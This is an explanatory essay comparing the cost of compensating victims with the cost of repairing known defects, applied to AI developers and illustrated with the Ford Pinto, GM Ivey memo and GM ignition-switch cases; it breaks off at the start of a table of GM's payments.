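# When compensating victims costs less than repairing a known AI defect

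## The choice between paying and repairing

A company sometimes learns that a product it has released harms people. It can repair the fault, leave it alone and compensate those who come forward, or do some of each. Economists and lawyers have studied this choice for decades, mostly for cars, drugs and household goods. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, with chatbots that talk to people in distress and software that steers cars. The option that costs the company least is often not the one that costs least overall, and the difference can be very large.

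The *developer* is the company that makes the AI system, and a *deployer* is a company that uses the system on or for others, as a hospital might use a diagnostic model. A *known defect* is a harmful fault that the developer has evidence of while people are still using the product. *Repair* means any change that removes or reduces the fault, including a patch, a new round of training, a return to an earlier version, a restriction on use, or withdrawal of the product. The *repair cost* is everything the developer gives up by making that change. Engineers' time may be the smallest part, since users may leave, revenue may fall, and the model may lose abilities along with the fault. OpenAI ran that last risk in 2025 when it tried to make ChatGPT less eager to agree with its users.

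### The developer's test and society's test

If the developer leaves the fault alone, it must expect to compensate some of the people who suffer from it. The *expected payout* is

number of people harmed × claim rate × average payment.

The *claim rate* is the share of those people who seek compensation and get it. Everyone who never connects the loss with the product, or gives up halfway, or loses in court, brings it down. Two further costs may follow. A regulator may impose a *civil penalty*, which goes to the state and not to the victims, and the developer may lose reputation, and future sales with it, once the public hears of the fault. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will therefore repair when

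repair cost < expected payout + penalties + lost reputation that the repair avoids.

In *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, Spier (2011) built a mathematical model of a manufacturer that discovers a danger after the sale and must pay for every injury. The manufacturer gains from buying a unit back only when the price is lower than the liability it expects if that unit stays in use. A recall can also damage a company's reputation. Spier cites an earlier study of car and drug recalls in which companies' share prices fell by far more than the direct cost of the recall. A developer that can hide a fault may therefore harm its reputation more by announcing a repair than by saying nothing, at least until someone else discovers the fault.

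Society's test uses a different figure. *Social harm* is the full loss to everyone the fault harms, whether or not they claim, and repair is worthwhile for society when

repair cost < social harm that the repair avoids.

This version leaves out compensation, because a payment moves money from developer to victim without undoing the loss. Product safety law has much the same aim. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes its purpose as getting producers to take precautions whose cost is justified by the damage they prevent.

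### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer will retire an AI product in one year. Before then, a known defect will harm 10,000 people, and each will lose $50,000. Removing the defect entirely would cost $60 million. Five percent of the victims will claim compensation, and each of them will receive the full $50,000. This example leaves out penalties and damage to reputation for now.

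The defect harms 10,000 people at $50,000 each, a total of $500 million, so a $60 million repair would leave society $440 million better off. But only 500 victims claim compensation, which costs the developer $25 million. Paying them is $35 million cheaper than repairing the defect, so the developer pays, and the other 9,500 victims bear $475 million in losses. Penalties and lost reputation would have to cost more than $35 million to make the developer choose repair.

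The break-even claim rate is the repair cost divided by what the developer would owe if every victim claimed. Here that is $60 million divided by $500 million, or 12%. If the claim rate is lower, a developer that considers only its own costs will not repair the defect. The table varies one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected payout | Repair cost | Social harm | Cheaper for the developer | Cheaper for society |
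|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $60 million | $500 million | Pay | Repair |
| Claim rate of 12% | $60 million | $60 million | $500 million | Equal | Repair |
| Cap of $20,000 per person | $10 million | $60 million | $500 million | Pay | Repair |
| Three years of use left | $75 million | $60 million | $1,500 million | Repair | Repair |
| Repair cost of $600 million | $25 million | $600 million | $500 million | Pay | Leave the fault |

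The third row applies a *damage cap*, a legal or contractual limit on what a victim can recover. The cap raises the break-even claim rate from 12% to 30% and probably lowers the actual claim rate too, since fewer lawyers will take a case worth $20,000 than one worth $50,000. A *judgment-proof* developer, one that could not pay what a court might award, benefits from a similar limit even without a statute. The fourth row shows that the same fault, at the same claim rate, is worth repairing in a product with three years left but not in one with a single year left. A developer therefore has the least reason to repair a model it is about to replace, even if users in the last year suffer as much as those in the first.

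How few victims actually claim compensation is an empirical question. The lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that the American insurer UnitedHealth is accused of using to cut off care, depends partly on how few patients appeal. UnitedHealth disputes the claims. Another reason for low claim rates is specific to AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was.

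### When leaving the fault is the better course

The two tests agree in the last row of the table. Repair would cost $100 million more than the harm it prevents, and a developer that had to compensate every victim in full would still pay the $500 million and leave the defect unrepaired. Repair could plausibly cost that much when the only option is to withdraw a system that millions of people find useful. Similarly, in Spier's model, people who value a product highly enough should keep using it despite the higher risk, and total withdrawal makes sense only for extreme dangers, such as a product certain to kill. Instead of withdrawing the system or staying silent, a developer can warn users and let each decide whether to keep using it. A warning costs little and may prevent much of the harm, provided that the people at risk are the ones who read it.

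The $600 million repair cost is the developer's loss, which may differ from society's. Suppose $560 million of it is profit that would pass to a rival with an equally good and safer product. Society then gives up only about $40 million to prevent $500 million of harm, so repair is the better choice after all. The developer's figure can also understate society's loss, because users who lose a tool they depend on may lose far more than they paid for it, and the developer's accounts record only what they paid. A developer's own estimate of its repair cost is therefore a poor guide to whether society should want the repair.

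### When the developer owes anything at all

So far we have assumed that every victim who claims wins, but in court the result depends on the legal route. Under *negligence*, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, a duty that van der Merwe and colleagues describe as owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably endangers, even without a contract. American courts often judge reasonableness by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent, a comparison known as the Hand formula after the judge who set it out in 1947. Negligence is therefore close to the social test. A developer that declined the $60 million repair would owe compensation for carelessness, but one that declined the $600 million repair might owe nothing. *Product liability* depends on whether the product was defective. In its strict form, the maker pays however careful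 it was, so the developer would owe compensation in both cases. Sharkey explains, however, that most American courts reserve the strict form for manufacturing errors and judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Faults in an AI model usually lie in its design, so the two routes may give similar results for AI. American courts have also not settled whether an AI system is a product. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a federal judge let product claims over a teenager's suicide go forward against the chatbot company Character.AI because they concerned specific design features. OpenAI, which faces twelve coordinated cases in California, describes ChatGPT as a service.

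The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and entitles victims to compensation without proof of fault. Under Article 11 of the text from the Council of the EU (2024), a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update within its control, so failure to repair can itself create the liability. Article 15 rules out contractual caps on what an injured person can recover. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which notes a recent official correction, says the directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial update after that date may bring an older product under it. The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological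 harm), damage to property, and loss of data that people do not use for their work, so it gives nothing to a person whom a faulty system wrongly refuses a loan. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, both of which should raise the claim rate. But a developer has to compensate only those who claim, and at a 5% claim rate it would still pay only a twentieth of what compensating every victim would cost.

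Liability may also fall on the deployer instead of the developer, in which case the developer's expected payout is zero at any claim rate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models liability for systems that produce confident falsehoods, such as a false research finding that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. In the model, the developer invests in accuracy because it is held accountable. Making the deployer liable is preferable only where this leads the deployer to check the system's output.

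### Punitive damages as a correction

*Punitive damages* are money that a court awards a victim beyond the loss, to punish and deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, gave them a narrower and more calculable job. On deterrence grounds, they argued, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The award then makes up for the cases that never reach a court. The rule is to multiply the loss by the reciprocal of the probability that the injurer has to pay, so

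multiplier = 1 ÷ claim rate.

At a claim rate of 5% the multiplier is 20. Each of the 500 claimants in the example receives $1 million, of which $50,000 is compensation and $950,000 is punitive, so the developer pays $500 million in all. That equals the social harm, so the private and social tests now agree at any repair cost. The developer repairs the fault if that costs $60 million and leaves it if the repair costs $600 million. At a multiplier of 2.4 the payout would equal the $60 million repair cost, and anything higher would make repair cheaper. But if the repair cost $200 million, a developer facing a multiplier of 2.4 would still refuse it, even though society would want it.

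In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied this reasoning to bedbugs. In 1998 an extermination firm found the insects in a Chicago motel and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. Over the next two years guests complained of bites and collected refunds, a manager asked in vain to close the building for treatment, and staff were told to call the bugs ticks. Two guests who stayed in an untreated room each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner, who upheld the awards, observed that the refunds may have cost the motel less than closing for a thorough fumigation, which is the comparison in the private test. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught. He also thought the company defended a small case stubbornly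 to scare off future plaintiffs, which would keep the claim rate down.

The motel had argued that the Constitution limited the punitive award to four times the compensation. Earlier that year the US Supreme Court had said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be lawful. Posner read this as a presumption and upheld a ratio of 37 to 1, but courts could allow less against a large company facing large individual claims. The full correction in the worked example needs a ratio of 19 to 1. At 9 to 1 the developer would pay a total of $250 million, enough to induce the $60 million repair but not one costing $300 million, which would also benefit society overall. Calandrillo (2012) argued that a ceiling of ten times compensation makes no economic sense and that the Court should abolish it. Courts also look for outrageous conduct before awarding punitive damages, whereas on the economic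 argument a low claim rate is reason enough.

The multiplier is hard to set because a court needs to know the claim rate, and usually only the developer has the data to estimate it. In the bedbug case nobody gave the jury a figure, and Posner suspected that it had simply settled on $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms. Large awards also attract more claimants. If the prospect of $1 million doubled the claim rate in the example to 10%, a court that kept the multiplier at 20 would charge the developer $1 billion, twice the harm, and push it into the wasteful $600 million repair. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, compared several ways of setting penalties and found that the multiplied sum is not always the best penalty. Under one method the right penalty is never higher than that sum, and under another it may be higher or lower. Polinsky and Shavell also questioned punishing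 companies at all, because shareholders and customers often bear the penalty while the responsible employees do not. That objection weakens the case for punitive damages as retribution more than as deterrence, which depends on changing the company's own financial calculation.

### What money cannot settle

A perfect multiplier would induce the developer to repair the defect. But if the developer paid anyway, the money would go to the 500 people who claimed, and the other 9,500 would get nothing.

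When a defect kills someone, compensation goes to the family and cannot restore what the victim lost. Neither test gives an answer until somebody puts a price on a life, and the answer can depend on that price. People outside any contract raise a different difficulty. A user can read a warning, weigh the risk and stop using the product, but a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car can do none of these and gets none of the product's benefits in exchange. In a suit involving such victims, now before a federal court in Florida, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. If courts accept that reply, the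 claim rate for such victims is zero, whatever their losses.

Another objection to the whole method is that a company that knows of a danger should remove it without weighing the costs. Posner touched on this with the example of a man who spits in another's face. If the victim could recover only compensation, he wrote, the offender could act "with impunity provided that he was willing to pay". The usual reply is that every useful product carries some known risk, and that a duty to remove all of it at any price would take cars off the road. This reply doesn't justify refusing a $60 million repair, which would cost less than the $500 million of harm it prevents. It is stronger when the repair costs $600 million. Even then, 10,000 people lose $50,000 each so that others can keep the product, and at a 5% claim rate nearly all of them go uncompensated. The developer could compensate them all for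 $500 million, which is still $100 million less than the repair. That would meet much of the objection for losses that money can restore, but very little of it where the defect kills people.

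## The Ford and General Motors cost memos of 1973

In 1973 staff at Ford and General Motors (GM) put a price on a life and compared it with the cost of a safer car. Ford's memo became the best-known evidence that companies would rather pay victims than repair a defect, although it was not about the Pinto, the car people associate with it, or the compensation Ford expected to pay. GM's memo fits that description better, and GM spent years denying that it had requested the memo.

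### Ford's sum

Ford's analysts were considering an $11-per-vehicle change that would reduce fuel leakage in crashes. The figures below come from Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*.

| Line | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
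| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Change to cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Change to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| Total cost | | | $137.5 million |

The cost is 2.8 times the benefit. Deaths make up nearly three-quarters of the benefit, so the result depends mostly on the $200,000 assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit would equal the cost if each death were valued at ($137.5 million − $13.5 million) ÷ 180, or about $0.69 million.

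US regulators now use a much higher figure, the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of 10,000 workers who each receive $910 a year for taking on a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted $9.1 million in its 2013 guidance and has raised the figure since. Consumer prices rose a little more than fivefold between 1973 and 2013, so Ford's break-even value of $0.69 million comes to about $3.6 million in 2013 money. At $9.1 million the benefit would have been more than twice the cost. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but Ford's conclusion would hold only if the value was below 40% of the 2013 figure, after inflation.

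### What the memo was for

In 1977 the Mother Jones article *Pinto Madness* said that Ford had left a dangerous fuel tank in its small Pinto for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". This account became widely accepted, but the law professor Gary Schwartz criticized it in detail in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) drew on Schwartz's work to examine how far legal blame implies moral blame.

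Part of the correction is in Ford's calculation itself, which covers 12.5 million vehicles, while Mother Jones counted just over two million Pintos on the road in 1977. Its heading refers to a rollover test in a proposed federal safety standard, whereas the Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions. Ford was also building Pintos by 1971, so a 1973 memo can't have decided the original design. According to Schwartz, the analysts were looking at all makers' vehicles in the United States and preparing an argument for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), not forecasting lawsuits. *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* on Overlawyered, a blog critical of product lawsuits, also summarises this account.

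Schwartz and Viscusi disagree about where the $200,000 figure came from. Schwartz traces it to the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, while Viscusi says Ford took it from typical court awards to the families of people killed. Schwartz's account fits better with a paper meant for a regulator. Either way, Ford's analysts counted every death and every serious burn, without reducing the total for victims who would never sue. They were therefore applying society's test rather than the developer's, though with too low a value for a life. Viscusi adds that lawyers suing Ford still used the analysis in court to portray the company as callous.

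### What the court found in Grimshaw v. Ford

The evidence against Ford over the Pinto was strong even without the memo. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, after which the Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns over his whole body.

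The California Court of Appeal reviewed what Ford's managers had known about the Pinto's fuel tank when it decided Ford's appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford had placed the tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. A proposed federal rule would have required cars to hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without significant leakage. When Ford ran a production Pinto into such a barrier at 21 miles per hour, the filler neck tore from the tank and a bolt head on the axle housing punctured the tank. Prototypes with a rubber bladder in the tank or a stiffer rear frame passed at about the same speed, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. The executives who approved production received these results. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that they went ahead to save the cost of the fixes.

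The court also listed what those fixes would have cost.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Side members to stiffen the rear frame | $2.40 |
| Cross members | $1.80 |
| Rear axle with a smooth housing | $2.10 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| All five together | $15.30 |
| Shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| "Flak suit" to absorb shock around the tank | $4.00 |
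| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

The $15.30 package would have kept the tank intact when a car the size of the Galaxie struck at 34 to 38 miles per hour, and so in the collision that killed Gray. Putting the tank above the axle would have made the car safe at 50 miles per hour or more.

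An appeal court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won, and Schwartz disputed parts of this account. Trial witnesses disagreed about whether the bladder was feasible, and a prosecution witness in a later criminal case said the bumper was about as bad as those of three rival small cars. Schwartz also found that the Pinto was no more dangerous overall than other small cars. A trial exhibit showed 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for all small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. But for fires after rear-end collisions, another Ford analysis, covering 1975 to 1980, put the Pinto's death rate at 2.74 against 2.24 for comparable cars. That comparison is rough, partly because one rival, the Volkswagen Beetle, had its tank at the front. Still, the Pinto did worse in the kind of crash where its tank was weak, and a good overall record doesn't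 make a cheap fix for that weakness less worthwhile.

Applying society's test to the Pinto, even roughly, requires an estimate of deaths. Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* reports that in 1994 the federal government attributed 150 deaths to a GM pickup truck and put that at five times the Pinto's toll, which implies about 30 for the Pinto. Fitting the full package to two million cars would have cost about $31 million, or roughly $1 million a death if it prevented all of them. The package fails the test at Ford's value of $200,000 a life but passes at the regulator's 2013 value, which is about $1.7 million in 1973 money. The $2.35 shield is easier to justify. Fitting it to the whole fleet would have cost $4.7 million, so at $200,000 a life it needed to prevent only 24 deaths to pay for itself. In 1978, after an NHTSA investigation, Ford agreed to recall the cars and fit a plastic shield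 against the same bolts, a longer filler pipe and a new seal for the fuel cap.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted a reduced punitive award of $3.5 million, which he did. The appeal court rejected both Ford's challenge to the award and Grimshaw's attempt to restore the original sum. Ford therefore owed him $6 million, about 2.4 times his loss. Under the multiplier rule, that would be the right amount if about 42% of victims of the fault obtained payment.

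### GM's sum

Edward Ivey, a young engineer working on fuel systems at GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote his *Value Analysis of Auto Fuel Fed Fire Related Fatalities* at the end of June 1973. According to the text in Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo*, he assumed that at most 500 people a year died in GM cars in crashes where fuel fires burned the bodies. He valued each death at $200,000 and spread the total over the 41 million GM cars then on American roads:

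500 × $200,000 ÷ 41 million = about $2.40 a car.

Ivey also estimated what it would be worth to GM to prevent such fires in new cars. GM built about 5 million cars a year, and cars of the current model year made up 11% of those on the road, so he assigned them 55 of the 500 deaths. At $200,000 per death, that came to $2.20 per new car. He warned that nobody knew how many of the burned victims had died from the impact rather than the fire. He also wrote that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life" and that no design could prevent every fire while cars ran on petrol.

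Unlike Ford's analysts, Ivey wrote of deaths "costing General Motors" money. His figure corresponds to the expected payout in the developer's test if every bereaved family claimed and received $200,000. The match is imperfect, though, because his figure may include more than payouts. Panish (2006), in *Statement of Brian J. Panish*, testified to a US Senate committee that Ivey had told GM's lawyers his analysis included losses to society and that he had taken the value of a life from an earlier GM report. Panish represented burn victims against GM, so his account of the company's motives is an opponent's.

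### Who asked for the Ivey memo

For years GM told courts that nobody at the company had ordered the analysis. Ivey testified repeatedly that he did not know why he had written it, could not say whether anyone had asked him to, and did not believe it had circulated. In 1998 a Florida judge ordered GM to hand over its lawyers' notes of interviews with him, and Mother Jones published parts of them. In one interview, which Panish dates to 1981, Ivey said he had written the memo "for Oldsmobile management" and had probably sent it to five or six managers and engineers. The notes of another interview record that he "did not do it on his own" and name two men who might have assigned it. Panish identifies a third, an engineer named Mutty, who was working with Ivey on where to put the tank.

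GM's lawyers wrote these notes for their own use and fought to keep them secret, so they are better evidence than Ivey's later testimony. They make it very likely that someone at GM asked for the analysis, but don't show that managers chose a design because of it. Panish relies on the order of events. In 1970 a GM safety board ordered that new designs place the tank over the rear axle, where it is better protected. GM then opposed the proposed federal rule that had prompted this order. After the government dropped the proposal, and within a year of Ivey's memo, Mutty recommended keeping the tank under the floor. Panish also points out that Ivey was not the only GM engineer to do such an analysis. In March 1974 another, Fisher, repeated the calculation with 600 deaths and got $2.00 a car. GM denied putting profit first. A spokeswoman called any suggestion that the company did not care about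 safety "reprehensible" and said that GM did not believe anyone could put a dollar value on a life.

The memo hurt GM most in a 1999 trial in Los Angeles. On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire burned Anderson, her four children and a family friend. The jury awarded them $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999) reported that GM blamed the driver and complained that its lawyers could not tell the jury he was drunk or present statistics on the Malibu's safety record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*, the trial judge cut the punitive award to $1.09 billion. The victims' lawyers offered to accept $300 million if GM recalled similar cars. GM refused and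 appealed, and the two sides settled in 2003 on undisclosed terms, according to Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘General Motors’*.

### Where the $8.59 came from

Accounts of the Malibu case usually compare Ivey's $2.40 with a repair that would have cost $8.59 a car. The $8.59 does not appear in Ivey's memo. Viscusi attributes it to the plaintiffs, citing a newspaper report of the verdict, and the Seattle Times reported it as an allegation by the victims' lawyers. Panish testified that GM had found the over-axle design would cost $8.59 more than the under-floor one, but he didn't name the document. Accounts also differ on what the repair was, since Viscusi describes a tank moved nine inches further from the bumper. The figure may well be accurate, since the plaintiffs' lawyers had GM's internal papers, but in all these accounts it comes from the people suing GM.

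Suppose the figure is right. Viscusi says that the repair failed GM's own test, since it cost about four times the $2.20 benefit, and that it passes easily once a life counts for $7 million, the typical estimate at the time of the trial. But Ivey's $2.20 covers only one year of deaths, and GM would pay for a new design once and get the benefit for as long as people drove the car. With 41 million cars on the road and 5 million built each year, a GM car lasted about eight years. If every new car had the safer tank, GM would eventually prevent up to 500 deaths a year at the cost of changing 5 million cars a year, so that

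500 × $200,000 ÷ 5 million = $20 a car.

Under Ivey's assumptions, an $8.59 repair was worth making if it prevented at least 43% of the deaths, or somewhat more if GM discounted savings in later years. The decision was therefore at least close, even without placing a higher value on a life.

GM's settlements over its pickup trucks suggest that the $200,000 was also too low as a forecast of payouts. From 1973 to 1987, GM built about nine million pickups with fuel tanks mounted outside the frame, where a side collision could rupture them. The Los Angeles Times' *GM Paid $495 Million in Suits* (2003) reported that by late 2000 the company had paid at least that much to settle claims over fires in these trucks, an average of more than $1.6 million a case. That is about twice Ivey's figure, even after adjusting for inflation. According to Mother Jones, GM engineers estimated in 1982 that a fix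 would cost $23 a truck. At that price, fixing all nine million would have cost about $207 million, less than half of what GM later paid in settlements.

By 1994, when the government found the trucks defective, the cheap repair was no longer available. A recall would have cost an estimated $1 billion, and regulators expected that leaving the trucks on the road would lead to about 32 more deaths. That is $31 million for each life saved, far more than the Department of Transportation would spend per life on a safety rule. GM instead agreed to put $51 million into federal safety programmes, which regulators expected to save more lives than a recall. Critics thought the official death count was much too low. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety put the number of deaths by 1998 at 800, while the government had counted 150. If the official figures are right, GM delayed until a repair that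 had been cheaper than compensating victims was no longer worth making, for the company or for society.

### How jurors treat a company that did the sum

Ford and GM both faced juries that had seen evidence that the companies weighed lives against money. Viscusi counted ten punitive awards of more than $100 million against American car makers in injury cases, and in five of them a risk analysis was part of the complaint. The count doesn't show whether juries were angry at the analysis or at the decision that followed it, and it leaves out any company that did an analysis, made the repair and was never sued.

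Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to isolate the effect of the analysis with an experiment on 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a car maker that decided against changing a vehicle's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. Courts had awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. After receiving standard instructions on punitive damages, participants decided whether to award them and how much. The versions differed in what the company had done before making its decision. A sequel with 206 people added two more versions.

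| What the company had done | Jurors favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, having thought the risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at the regulator's $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
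| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved other parts of the car (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors awarded more against a company that had weighed costs against lives, and they awarded the most when it had followed the regulator's own method. At $3 million a life, ten deaths come to $30 million, less than the $40 million repair, so a federal agency would have reached the same answer as the company. Viscusi thinks jurors treated the company's value for a life as an anchor, a number they felt they had to exceed to send a message. Awards fell to the level for a company that had done no analysis only in the version with an explanation. According to the summary of the original paper, analyses made punitive awards more frequent, but according to Viscusi's 2015 article, the analyses mainly changed their size.

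The participants read a short written case and decided alone, without lawyers or witnesses. Real juries deliberate, and Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collected this and about twenty related experiments, reports that deliberation made awards larger and less predictable. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to real verdicts, though the ranking of the versions may carry over. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply published with the original paper, MacCoun thought the result should surprise nobody after the uproar over Ford's $11. The experiment also had no version in which the company made the repair after doing the analysis, though such repairs are the main benefit a company gets from the analysis.

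### Whether to write the sum down

The law gives companies a reason to write such analyses, although a company lawyer could conclude from all this that nobody should. A company that never weighed up a precaution has little defence under the Hand formula. Danley cites Schwartz's observation that, two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court adopted a design-defect test that encourages manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. Even so, jurors continued to find the weighing itself offensive.

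Avoiding the memo would not have saved Ford, because the appeal court relied on crash tests, the prices of the fixes, two internal reports from 1970 and 1971 and the testimony of a former executive. A car maker needs crash tests and parts prices, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use them to do the calculation. Hiding a memo doesn't work in the long run either. GM kept Ivey's interviews secret for 17 years, and when they came out, jurors learned both what he had calculated and that GM had given courts a different story. A company can control whether it values lives at the regulator's figure, counts harm over the whole life of the product, and makes the repair when the calculation supports it. Many companies still write down calculations that fall short of this, as Meta's documents on scam advertisements suggest.

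Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that analyse safety features using federal methods and the Department of Transportation's value of a life. If the analysis showed that a feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence and plaintiffs could not introduce it. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the company would lose this protection. The safe harbour would remove a reason for companies to keep quiet, but they would still choose the figures for deaths and repair costs and the period covered, and a mistake in any of these could protect a bad decision. Ivey's figure for new cars would have been too low even with the right value of a life, because he counted only the first year. Viscusi suggests that companies could file their analyses with the department for review and approval. A reviewer who asked how long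 GM's cars stayed on the road would have caught Ivey's omission.

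## General Motors' ignition switch and the economics of recalls

In 2005, GM engineers priced a stronger ignition switch for the company's small cars and decided that it cost too much. GM did not recall the cars until 2014. It then opened a compensation fund and invited claims from everyone the faulty switch had harmed. Those claims are rare evidence of how much harm a company can miss in its own count.

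### A decade without a recall

An ignition switch holds the key in one of four positions: off, accessory, run or crank. Steinzor (2015), in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"*, explains that a spring presses a small plunger into a groove at each position, so turning the key takes some force. GM's new switch required so little force that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from run to accessory while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and left the airbags unable to inflate in a crash.

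Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), strengthening it would have required more changes to a part that had already needed an electrical redesign, and DeGiorgio signed an email to the supplier, Delphi, as "tired of the switch from hell". GM fitted the switch in the Saturn Ion and then in the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004. Complaints began almost at once. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing record, includes a June 2003 warranty report on an Ion with 3,474 miles on it, whose owner had bumped the key and shut the car off. GM received more than 130 similar warranty claims over the next decade.

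In March 2005 a GM engineer, Jack Weber, reported that his knee had switched off a Cobalt while he was driving it. Steven Oakley, the manager who logged the report, left it at the lowest severity level, which was the default. Oakley later said he had thought the fault was a safety issue but had deferred to engineers who told him it wasn't.

GM considered and rejected repairs in 2004 and 2005. According to its documents, tooling and parts would cost too much and no solution was "an acceptable business case". Representative Diana DeGette told the House committee that the cost increase was 57 cents. GM also turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead, in December 2005, it sent dealers a bulletin telling them to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings and to offer an insert for the key. The bulletin avoided the word "stall",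 which Oakley called a "hot" word at GM because it suggested a safety problem. Of the hundreds of thousands of owners, more than 500 received the insert.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars and kept the old part number. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, note that he asked a GM committee to change the switch in 2005 and the committee refused. The new part protected only later buyers. The change also confused GM's investigators, who could not explain why airbag failures dropped sharply in later models. DeGiorgio told them that the switch had never changed. He has since said that he does not remember authorizing the change.

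People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a 2006 crash that killed two teenage girls in a Cobalt, found the switch in the accessory position, and concluded that this had disabled the airbags. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, but none of the engineers working on the problem recalled seeing it before 2014. Also in 2007, the head of the defects assessment division at NHTSA, the car safety regulator, proposed an investigation into Cobalt airbags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The agency declined to investigate that year and again in 2010.

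By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that it might face punitive damages for leaving the problem unfixed for so long. Federal prosecutors say GM knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. In 2013 an expert for a family suing GM compared switches from two model years and found that they differed. GM took another ten months to act. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2014 agreement that settled the agency's case over the delay, GM began the recall on 7 February 2014 with 619,122 cars and had expanded it to 2.19 million in the United States by 28 March.

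GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, which made that recall much bigger. About 1.37 million of the cars came from model years that GM had built with the faulty switch. The other 823,788 were later cars in which a dealer might have fitted an old switch as a spare, and GM could not easily tell which version a repaired car had received.

### The sums GM paid

At 57 cents each, stronger switches for all 1.37 million original cars would have cost about $780,000 in parts. Even at the $200,000 that Ford put on a life in 1973, preventing four deaths would have covered that cost. Tooling would have cost extra, and the 57-cent price applies only to cars GM had yet to build, because repairing a car already on the road also requires a letter to the owner and a visit to a dealer. Even with these added costs, the total would have been far less than what GM eventually paid.

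| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
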